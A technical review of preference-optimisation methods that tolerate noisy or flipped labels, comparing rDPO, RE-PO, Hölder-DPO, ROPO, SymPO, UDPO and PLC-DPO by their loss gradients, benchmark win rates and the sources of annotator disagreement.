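The main rDPO experiment used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and its scores were treated as ground truth. After dropping pairs with nearly equal scores, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. Trained on these noisy labels, rDPO produced reviews with an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. These conditions matched the theory closely, since the flips were random, no pairs had nearly equal scores, and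 the researchers had set the noise rate themselves.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where the noise rate is unknown, an ε of 0.1 worked best of the four values tried. rDPO improved a Llama-2-7B model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. With GPT-2 Large the order was the same, but rDPO led DPO by only about two points.

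### The push on one contradicted label

Although rDPO corrects for wrong labels on average, it pushes harder than DPO on each of them. Take a label that the model strongly contradicts, with S = −5 and p = 0.0067, and set the noise rate to 0.1:

- DPO: 1 − p = 0.993
- Label smoothing: 1 − p − ε = 0.993 − 0.1 = 0.893
- rDPO: 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) = 0.993 + 0.125 = 1.118
- RE-PO, with η = 0.9: w − p = 0.057 − 0.007 = 0.050

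rDPO adds the same 0.125 to the push of every label. The addition helps when the label is correct and hurts when it is wrong, and since correct labels are more common, the total comes out right. The table shows this for ten similar pairs, nine with correct labels and one with a wrong label, when the model already favours the better answers by a margin of 5. A positive total moves the model further towards the better answers.

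| Method | Each correct label, S = 5 | The wrong label, S = −5 | Total towards the better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.993 | −0.93 |
| Label smoothing | −0.093 | 0.893 | −1.73 |
| rDPO | 0.132 | 1.118 | +0.07 |
| RE-PO | 0.006 | 0.050 | +0.003 |

The total for rDPO equals the total DPO would give if all ten labels were correct. With DPO, the one wrong label outweighs the nine correct ones and lowers the margin. With label smoothing, all ten labels lower it, because even a correct label lowers the margin once it exceeds 2.2, and here it is 5. RE-PO also keeps the margin from falling, but does so by giving the wrong label almost no weight.

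With enough labels on similar pairs, rDPO and RE-PO even converge to the same probability, which is 0.875 for the pair with a fifth of its labels wrong if both assume a noise rate of 0.1. They differ when the model can fit a pair on its own, because the other nine labels then can't offset a wrong one. The rDPO loss for a single label has no minimum. At large margins it falls by 0.125 for every unit added to S, so the model can always lower the loss by memorising a wrong label more firmly. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO's updates on flipped labels are more aggressive in the wrong direction, and rely on the average to correct them.

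### Hölder-DPO: letting extreme labels fade out

In robust statistics, the influence of an observation is how much it shifts the final estimate. Some estimators only limit this influence. Others are "redescending", and *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) explains that this means the influence of extreme outliers tends to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues check whether preference training methods have this property. As S becomes more negative, the push approaches 1 in DPO, 0.9 in label smoothing and 1.125 in rDPO, with ε at 0.1 in the last two, so none of the three is redescending.

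DPO can be derived as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between the labels' distribution and the model's that is very sensitive to outliers. Hölder-DPO substitutes a divergence from a more robust family. For a single label, the loss is

L = −(1 + γ) σ(S)^γ + γ σ(S)^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive constant, set to 2 in most of the experiments. Differentiating gives a push of

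γ(1 + γ) p^γ (1 − p)².

The factor p^γ makes the push vanish when the model gives the label almost no probability. At S = −5 and γ = 2, the push is 6 × 0.0067² × 0.993², or about 0.0003. RE-PO's loss, which Cao and colleagues published four months later, passes the same test for any fixed reliability below 1, because its push also falls to zero, though in proportion to p rather than to p² as in Hölder-DPO.

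The guarantee assumes that a model that had learned the true preferences would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This holds for random flips on clear-cut pairs. When the two responses are almost equally good, both labels have a probability near 0.5, so a flipped label can't be recognized as an outlier.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. With γ = 2, their formula reduces to

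1 − ε = mean(p) × mean(p²) / mean(p³),

with the means taken over all labels. If three quarters of the labels have a p of 1 and the rest have a p of 0, each mean is 0.75 and the estimated noise rate is 25%, as it should be. The method then flags that share of the labels, starting with the lowest p. But suppose that no label is wrong, and half the pairs are close calls with a p of 0.5 while the others have a p of 1. The means are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the formula gives a noise rate of 17%. It can mistake a mixture of easy and hard pairs for annotator error.

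In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's results depended on γ.

| γ | Average sentiment score | Estimated noise rate | Share of flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

At the default of 2, nearly every label the method flagged was wrong, but it found only about 55% of the flipped labels. At 6 it found about 86%. A developer who does not know the noise rate would have no direct way to tell that 6 was better.

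Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. This test is easy because a model can detect a flipped label from GPT-4's style. A harder test used OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. For an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's in 63.1% of cases with Hölder-DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%.

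Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to HH-RLHF without flipping any labels, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had got their best results on HH data by assuming 10%. Removing the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged improved every method Fujisawa and colleagues tried, and DPO on the reduced data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data. However, when they read the flagged pairs, they found many prompts that a model should refuse, where both answers supplied the requested information. Such pairs may be bad training data, but not because somebody chose the wrong answer. The improvement is therefore better evidence that Hölder-DPO works as a filter than that 25% of the labels are wrong.

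### ROPO: alternating training and filtering

ROPO filters preference pairs during training. It trains the model with a noise-tolerant loss, computes the loss of every pair, drops the pairs with the highest losses, and repeats. Dropping a pair also removes its prompt, so ROPO recovers some of the lost information through rejection sampling, which generates candidates and keeps only the suitable ones.

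The filter assumes that a high loss is a sign of a wrong label. Plain DPO would make wrong labels harder to detect, because its gradients are largest for labels that conflict with the model's predictions, and training on those labels lowers their losses. ROPO therefore adds a second term to the DPO loss, which reduces the gradients from uncertain pairs and keeps wrong labels easier to distinguish. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) traces this term to two losses from research on classification with noisy labels. The version of *ROPO* published at ICML in 2025 reports better results than every baseline under random label flips and four kinds of more realistic noise, with a lead that grew as the noise increased.

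ROPO needs no annotator identities, second model or clean labels. But its filter is firmer than muting, because a dropped pair cannot influence whether the model's predicted preference changes, while a muted label can regain its influence as soon as that prediction changes.

### SymPO: a loss that needs no noise rate

Some losses make rDPO's correction unnecessary. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(S) + ℓ(−S) is the same constant C for every margin. One example is σ(−S), since σ(−S) + σ(S) = 1. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the average loss is

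(1 − ε) ℓ(S) + ε ℓ(−S) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(S) + εC.

Label noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best model is the same as with clean labels for any noise rate ε below one half, and training does not require knowing ε.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, build Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) on symmetric losses and show that it can handle errors that are more common in one direction than the other. However, the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. The loss σ(−S) has its minimum at an unlimited margin whether 80% or 55% of the labels on a pair agree. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the learned scores still rank answers correctly and that a correct ranking is enough to improve the model. In their experiments, SymPO matched or beat existing robust methods when noise was high.

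### UDPO is RE-PO with a fixed reliability

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the probability that a noisy annotator would choose each answer, and work back to a loss for the noise-free model. Their Unbiased Direct Preference Optimization (UDPO), presented at ICML 2026, minimises

L = −log( (e^S + a) / (e^S + 1) ), with a = ε / (1 − ε).

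RE-PO's two steps also collapse into a single loss, −log( ησ(S) + (1 − η)σ(−S) ). Since σ(S) is e^S / (e^S + 1) and σ(−S) is 1 / (e^S + 1), that loss equals

−log η − log( (e^S + (1 − η)/η) / (e^S + 1) ).

With η = 1 − ε, the second term is the UDPO loss, and the first is a constant that does not affect training. UDPO is therefore RE-PO with a fixed reliability that the developer chooses. Its push at S = −5 is also 0.050.

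Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had also written down this loss in 2024, as the likelihood of the noisy labels. They set it aside as biased because its average over random flips does not equal the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it is minimized by the same model as the clean loss. Both descriptions of UDPO are correct, but rDPO has the stronger property of equaling the clean loss at every margin when averaged over flips.

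Cao and colleagues' ablation lacks a run in which η stays fixed throughout training, and the UDPO experiments come close to providing one. Wang and colleagues trained four models and had GPT-5 compare their answers from before and after preference training. The first two columns of the table average six settings, which combine HH-RLHF and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. The last two use UltraFeedback with no added flips. Dr. DPO, another robust loss, favours the pairs in a batch that the model already fits well.

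| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| Label smoothing | 70.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| rDPO | 84.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 85.3 | 76.6 | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 60.6 |

A fixed reliability is evidently enough for a large gain over DPO, but it is less clear whether the gain comes from handling wrong labels. On TL;DR without added flips, Llama-3.2-3B scored 72.2% with DPO, 86.3% with UDPO and 86.5% with IPO, which has no model of label errors. IPO's distinctive feature is a finite target for the margin, so much of DPO's deficit without added flips may come from overfitting. With 40% of the labels flipped, UDPO scored 77.2% and IPO 69.3%, so the noise model did help when there was a lot of noise.

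UDPO still needs a value for a, which Wang and colleagues tune. They prove that the loss keeps its minimum in the right place whenever the true noise rate is at or below the assumed one, so overestimating the noise is safe. A single value, set high enough, can therefore cover pairs with different noise rates, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* models a separate flip probability for each pair.

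The proof assumes that every pair has one answer that is certainly better. Without that assumption, overestimating the noise makes the model certain about pairs on which people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A and nobody makes a mistake. With an assumed noise rate of 0.3 or more, UDPO treats all the disagreement as error and increases the margin for A without limit. A developer who cares only about which answer wins may accept this, but the model's confidence then doesn't reflect how divided people are.

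### PACMR-DPO: learning the weights

The methods so far fix in advance how a label's weight depends on the margin. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) learns this relationship with a small neural network. Its inputs are the margin and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards, which shows whether the model has come to favour both answers or neither. Its output is a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the pair's DPO loss.

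Qu and colleagues first work out what ideal weights would do. Suppose the true probability of preferring A is 0.9 and 10% of labels are flipped, so that 82% of labels favour A. The odds in the labels are then 4.6 to 1 instead of the true 9 to 1. Giving labels for A about twice the weight of labels for B restores the true odds. They prove that adjusting the network until the resulting language model performs best on a separate set of clean labels yields such weights.

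Most developers lack clean labels, so the practical method, PACMR-DPO, uses reworded prompts instead. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaves the two answers unchanged, and adjusts the weights so that the model's preference stays the same under the reworded prompt. A preference memorised from a wrong label may depend on the exact wording, while one based on the content should stay the same when the wording changes.

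But consistency is weaker evidence than a correct label. A model that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, because rewording the prompt does not change the answers' lengths. The proof about clean labels also does not carry over to consistency. In tests on TL;DR and HH-RLHF, Qu and colleagues found the clearest gains over other DPO variants at medium and high rates of random flips. These flips have no pattern for the model to learn, so a consistency check is best suited to exposing them.

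### When muting discards the correction

The table of ten similar pairs covered the case where the model was right. If the model instead favours the worse answers by a margin of 5, it contradicts the nine correct labels. The net push towards the better answers, after subtracting the wrong label's push, is then 8.9 in DPO and 9.9 in rDPO. In RE-PO and UDPO it is 0.45, about as much as from a single label on which the model is undecided. In Hölder-DPO with γ at 2 it is 0.002, so the model would barely move.

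Random flips alone are unlikely to produce such a model, but systematic errors can. If most annotators choose the longer answer regardless of quality, the model comes to contradict most strongly the labels of the careful minority who chose a short, correct answer. Muting keeps those labels from correcting the model, and a filter like ROPO's may remove them. DPO and rDPO are safer here, but they wouldn't recover the better answers either, because the careful annotators are in the minority.

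RE-PO can retain some of these labels if the data record which annotator gave each one. At S = −5, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.99 has a push of 0.39, nearly eight times that of a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9. This helps only if the annotator's high reliability estimate comes from other pairs, where the model was right.

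## PLC-DPO: adding ties, and an outside test of RE-PO

RE-PO and most of the robust losses treat a label as either right or wrong. When an annotator's reliability is above one half, RE-PO can reduce the influence of that annotator's labels but never reverse it. Posterior Label Correction DPO (PLC-DPO), which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, also allows for labels that carry no information because the two answers are about equally good or bad, and it can train the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. Cho and colleagues also ran RE-PO on their own models and data, where it did slightly worse on average than plain DPO.

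### Three states for each label

PLC-DPO starts from the DPO margin S and measures how it compares with other recent margins. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s, with a weight of 2% on the newest batch, and computes the standardized margin

z = (S − μ) / s.

Each label then gets three scores, one for each state it could be in:

- correct: log a₁ + z/0.55
- reversed: log a₂ − z/0.55
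- uninformative: log a₃ − |z|/1.15

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are starting weights. The values 0.55 and 1.15 come from the "aggressive" preset used for the main results. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives three weights that add up to 1.

Each state has its own loss. A correct label has the DPO loss, −log σ(S), and a reversed label has the DPO loss for the swapped pair, −log σ(−S). An uninformative label has the loss log(1 + e^|S|), which equals the larger of the other two. This loss is lowest at S = 0, so minimising it moves the margin S towards zero.

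Margins mean little early in training, so PLC-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of steps. It then mixes in the weighted sum of the three losses, with a mixing weight γ that rises to at most 0.85. A confidence gate scales γ for each pair. If q is the largest of the three weights, the gate is

C = ((q − 1/3) / (2/3))^0.8,

which is 0 when the three states are equally likely and 1 when one of them has all the weight. The final loss is (1 − γC) times the DPO loss plus γC times the weighted sum.

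### A strongly negative margin and one near zero

Suppose the margins have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and γ has reached 0.85. Cho and colleagues do not list the starting weights, so they are assumed equal in this example.

A pair with a margin of −0.6 is two standard deviations below the mean. Its scores are −3.64 for correct, 3.64 for reversed and −1.74 for uninformative, which gives the reversed state a weight of 0.99 and opens the gate almost fully. In the final loss, the swapped label gets 84% of the weight and the recorded one gets 16%. As in RE-PO, the push on S is the weight on the recorded label minus the model's probability p. Here the push is 0.16 − 0.35 = −0.19, so the update moves the model further from the recorded label.

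The table compares this pair with one whose margin is close to zero and one whose margin is exactly average.

| Margin S | z | Correct | Reversed | Uninformative | DPO push | RE-PO push, η = 0.9 | PLC-DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −2.0 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

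In the middle row, the model slightly favours the chosen answer, but "reversed" is the most likely state because the margin is below average. Luo and colleagues avoid this in their method by dividing margins by their spread without subtracting the mean, so a negative value still means disagreement. In the bottom row, the gate closes and PLC-DPO becomes plain DPO. With equal starting weights, "uninformative" is never the most likely state, so the gate is nearly closed where that state has the most weight. Other starting weights would change the lower two rows much more than the top one.

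RE-PO uses the margin itself. A margin of −0.6 is weak evidence against a label, so the label confidence w is still 0.83 and training pushes the model towards the label. PLC-DPO compares the margin with those of other pairs, and at z = −2 the odds of "reversed" over "correct" are about 1,400 to 1. Those odds aren't tied to how often such labels are actually wrong, so Cho and colleagues describe the weights as signals for choosing a training action, not as calibrated probabilities. Standardizing helps because multiplying every margin by the same constant then changes nothing, whereas RE-PO's w depends on the scale set by β. But some pairs will always have below-average margins, even if every label is correct.

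The reversal is also limited to labels that the model mildly contradicts. When the model strongly contradicts a label, PLC-DPO only weakens the push towards it. This is because γ never exceeds 0.85, so at least 15% of the weight stays on the recorded label when S is negative. Once the margin falls below −1.73, the model gives that label a probability below 0.15, and training pushes the model towards it again. At S = −5 the push is about 0.14, nearly three times RE-PO's 0.05.

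### RE-PO across 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO and five rivals on four datasets, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models fine-tuned only to imitate chat answers. They compared each trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no better than DPO. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, picked the winners. The table gives average win rates over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. HH-Golden is the Golden HH data described earlier, and γ-PO sets a separate target margin for each pair.

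| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |

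RE-PO stays close to 50% on every dataset. Its worst result is with Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, where it averages 44.0% and loses to DPO on six of seven benchmarks. PLC-DPO averages 63.3% with the same model and data. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which are relatively clean, no method improves on DPO by even one point on average.

rDPO ranks second only because of HH-Golden. Without that dataset, it averages 47.1%, below RE-PO's 48.8%. It is also unclear which method the rDPO row describes, because the list of baselines credits rDPO to a paper about separating length from quality in DPO, not to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

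The 57 results are far from independent, since they come from only ten trained models per method. Every benchmark also counts equally, although Vicuna and MT-Bench have 80 prompts each and the UltraFeedback test set has 2,000. With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points if every prompt is a win or a loss.

RE-PO did better on two smaller models that Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which are not among the 57. It averaged 53.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, close to PLC-DPO's 54.2%, and 51.3% on Phi-2, where PLC-DPO averaged 59.4%. Including these two models, RE-PO beat DPO with three of the five starting models on UltraFeedback.

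### Injected flips and injected ties

RE-PO assumes random label flips, so its advantage over DPO should grow as flips become more common. Cho and colleagues flipped labels in Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the modified datasets. The table shows the average win rate on three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same flipped labels.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO |
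|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k | none | 50.0 | 25.9 | 46.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| Nectar-60k | 30% | 72.3 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | none | 50.9 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 20% | 60.5 | 62.0 | 49.4 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 30% | 69.5 | 68.7 | 49.8 |

RE-PO gained nine points on Nectar-60k but almost nothing on ORPO-mix-40k. This is stronger evidence against RE-PO than the average over the 57 combinations, because a method for handling noise has little to improve on clean data. ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on the noisy data but did much worse than DPO on clean Nectar-60k.

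In a smaller test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped and compared each method's model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate on Vicuna was 61.9% for PLC-DPO, 56.9% for ROPO, 38.8% for RE-PO and 26.9% for rDPO. RE-PO's win rate fell as noise rose, though less than rDPO's.

To test how the methods handle ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and randomly marked one answer in each as chosen. As the share of ties rose from 0% to 30%, the average win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5% for PLC-DPO and from 46.8% to 51.6% for RE-PO. They attribute the difference to PLC-DPO's third state, arguing that a method with two states has to treat one answer in every tie as better.

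The weights suggest that the third state, "uninformative", accounts for only part of the effect. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the set with 30% ties, the average weight on "uninformative" was 0.094 for ties and 0.084 for other pairs. The weight on "reversed" differed more, at 0.194 for ties and 0.127 for other pairs. PLC-DPO seems to handle ties largely by splitting its weight between the given label and its reverse, which weakens the push toward either response.

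On MultiPref, the average weight PLC-DPO put on "uninformative" also rose only slightly with human disagreement, though in the right order. It was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with dissent, and 0.100 for pairs that annotators most often called a tie. Even in the last group, PLC-DPO put nine tenths of the weight on one response being better than the other.

The component tests support the same conclusion. On four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 59.0%. The average fell to 57.6% without the uninformative state and to 51.6% without the reversed state. A version that only reduced the weight of doubtful labels scored 53.4%, close to RE-PO's 53.9% on the same benchmarks. Cho and colleagues chose these four because they showed the clearest trends. That choice excludes MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, where PLC-DPO did worse than DPO with this model.

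### Why the two groups' results differ

RE-PO improved DPO with both models that Cao and colleagues tried, but Cho and colleagues' later test differed in almost every respect. They started from models without preference training instead of instruct models, trained on other models' answers instead of the models' own, and scored answers with a reward model without correcting for length. RE-PO could work in one setting and not in the other. Cao and colleagues warn that it may fail when the starting model's preferences are badly wrong, although a model without preference training does not necessarily have such preferences.

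The size of the margins may matter most. RE-PO departs from DPO only when the model strongly contradicts a label. Assuming a reliability of 0.9, the two doubtful labels that Cao and colleagues present had margins of about −5.5 and −6.7. If margins in the later test mostly stayed between −1 and 1, RE-PO would have acted like DPO with slightly weaker updates. Win rates would then be expected to fall near 50%. PLC-DPO would still have reversed many labels, because it rescales the margins. The distribution of margins in the RE-PO runs, or the final value of η, would show whether this happened.

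The choice of settings could also have lowered RE-PO's scores. Cho and colleagues say they followed each rival's published description, but do not list the starting η or the update rate they used for RE-PO. In the original experiments, RE-PO beat DPO on the length-controlled win rate with every choice of these two settings, so poor settings would more easily explain a small gain over DPO than a loss to it. Cho and colleagues also compared three presets of PLC-DPO on the evaluation benchmarks, but report no such comparison for RE-PO.

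The main results may also reflect chance, because each comes from a single training run. In a separate test with three random seeds, Cho and colleagues compared three DPO models with a fixed DPO reference and got average win rates of 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.9% on UltraFeedback. The reference had the same seed as one of the three. If those two tied at 50%, the other two models averaged about 46% and 45% on the two benchmarks, respectively. Retraining DPO with a different seed thus lowered the win rate by four to five points, while RE-PO lost to DPO by six to eight points on these benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B. If the reference turned out unusually well by chance, that could account for much of RE-PO's deficit, but not for the 19-point gap between RE-PO and PLC-DPO, since both were compared with the same reference.

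PLC-DPO's scores vary too. Its main results for Qwen2.5-7B average 65.7% across UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna, but in a sweep of 24 settings with the same model and benchmarks, Cho and colleagues report 58.3% for the default settings and 64.4% for the best ones. All 24 settings beat DPO, which is good evidence that PLC-DPO helps in this setup but weaker evidence of the exact size of the gain. Over three seeds, PLC-DPO averaged 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 54.8% on UltraFeedback, while ROPO averaged 58.1% and 55.8%. That test did not include RE-PO.

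As a check, the Qwen2.5-7B answers were also judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna fell from 76.9% with the reward model to 61.3% with Claude. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude gave PLC-DPO a win rate of 56.8% and ROPO 56.5%. PLC-DPO therefore still shows a gain with a different judge, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the reward model.

Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method and Cao and colleagues were promoting RE-PO, so each group had more reason to tune its own. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues included RE-PO in their experiments. The closest other evidence is favourable. UDPO, which is RE-PO with a fixed, tuned reliability, clearly beat DPO in tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that RE-PO's loss can help when its settings suit the model and data, but that RE-PO does not reliably improve on DPO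 without tuning.

### When a model grades its own labels

PLC-DPO uses the model's margins to decide which labels to reverse, then trains the model on the reversed labels, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Suppose the model learns from its first batches to favour long answers. Labels that favour short answers then have low margins, PLC-DPO reverses some of them, and training on the reversed labels strengthens the bias. The risk is milder with RE-PO, because a label that is given little weight does little to correct the model but does not push it further the wrong way.

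Cho and colleagues checked for this by flipping 20% of the labels and measuring whether the flipped ones received a higher weight on "reversed". They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn flipped label has a higher weight than a randomly drawn unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PLC-DPO reached 0.731, with average weights of 0.473 on flipped labels and 0.197 on the rest. Because unflipped labels are four times as common, they still received about 62% of the total weight on "reversed". Some of the unflipped labels may already have been wrong in UltraFeedback.

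If early mistakes compounded, a longer warm-up should make the weights more accurate. Cho and colleagues extended it from 7% to 30% of training, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734. The average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. They also found that the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all correction. These results make it unlikely that early mistakes compounded, but they wouldn't reveal a bias that the model learned from consistently biased labels during the warm-up itself.

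The ablation without warm-up also removed the confidence gate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up. It lowered the average on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 48.9% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, setting only the warm-up to zero gave 57.9%, almost the same as the default's 58.3%. The gate, or the gradual rise of γ that remained in the sweep, seems to matter more than the initial period of plain DPO.

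Results were much worse when the errors were less random. In another test, Cho and colleagues corrupted what they call hard pairs, but they don't specify how they chose them. At 5% corruption the AUROC was 0.293, so the corrupted labels usually looked more trustworthy than the others. It was 0.493 at 20% and rose above chance only at 30%, to 0.592. At low rates, the weight on "reversed" went mostly to the wrong labels, though Cho and colleagues present the growth in its total as a clear response to the corruption.

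Their outside check on clean data also has a weakness. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the weight on "reversed" predicted whether a reward model disagreed with the recorded label, with an AUROC of 0.779. Cho and colleagues call this reward model independent, and it played no part in training, but they cite the same source for it as for the judge of their main results. The check shows that PLC-DPO tends to reverse labels that the judge's family of models would also reverse. This helps explain the high win rates but does not establish that those labels were wrong.

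Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO in October 2026 with its released settings and the same judge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds, and measured win rates against DPO trained on unflipped labels. The table also includes their method, RW-DPO, which estimates a separate reliability for each label. The last two columns give the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped labels.

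| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO correction on flipped labels | RW-DPO correction on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO remained robust when tested by a group promoting its own method, but its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.731, perhaps because Luo and colleagues computed the weights from the final model, which had been trained on every flipped label twice. Cho and colleagues accumulated them over a single epoch, when the model had not yet memorised many of the labels.

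Spreading corrections evenly over right and wrong labels is not enough to explain the gain either. Label smoothing does that, and it averaged 36.8% across the three flip rates, against 54.0% for PLC-DPO. The gain must depend on which margins PLC-DPO corrects, though its corrections do not single out the flipped labels. RW-DPO's corrections targeted flipped labels about twice as well as chance, but its answers did no better with the judge.

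## When annotators disagree because they want different things

An annotator who picks the shorter of two good answers may simply like short answers. RE-PO can only treat that label as matching the latent consensus or as an error. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues defended this choice. They named pluralism, meaning that reasonable people hold different values, as one source of disagreement, but argued that for a single preference model, structured disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise". The final version omits this argument. It defines the hidden preference as the label one would get without annotation errors, and attributes noise to causes such as inattention, misunderstanding and varying expertise. The method did not change, so it still counts a minority's taste as error.

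### Where the equivalence holds

Opposite preferences can be indistinguishable from labeling errors. Suppose a share ρ of annotators choose answer A over B with probability p, and everyone else has the opposite preference on every pair. A random annotator then chooses A with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − p), which is RE-PO's formula with ρ in place of the reliability η. If the labels don't identify the annotators, a population in which 30% want the opposite produces the same distribution of labels as one in which everyone errs 30% of the time.

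Annotators in a minority rarely want the opposite of what the majority wants on everything. People who like short answers, for example, still want correct ones. If we know who gave each label, we can also distinguish a population with a minority preference from one where everyone makes occasional mistakes, because the same people keep disagreeing with the majority. Even when the labels look identical, correcting a mistake gives the annotator what they wanted, while overruling a preference does not.

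There is still a good case for seeking one consensus. A developer who releases a single model has to choose how it answers each prompt, and following the majority pleases more people than following the minority. Many dissenting labels are also slips or passing moods. In the small repeat test described at the start, users changed about a third of their own choices within three days, and a model that treated every dissent as a distinct taste would also learn from these slips and moods. The case is strongest for questions of fact, where a minority may just be wrong, and weakest for style and values.

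### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten causes, shown here as percentages of the disputed pairs they examined. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Style | Length | 38 | 44 |
| Style | Format | 20 | 32 |
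| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Style | Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14 | 24 |

MultiPref's annotators disagree far more over refusals, probably because some of its prompts come from a dataset about harmful requests. Only the last row clearly involves answers that are right or wrong. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer was a first-person introduction to a robust and scalable database, while the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both are sensible readings of the prompt, so more careful annotators might still disagree about which is better.

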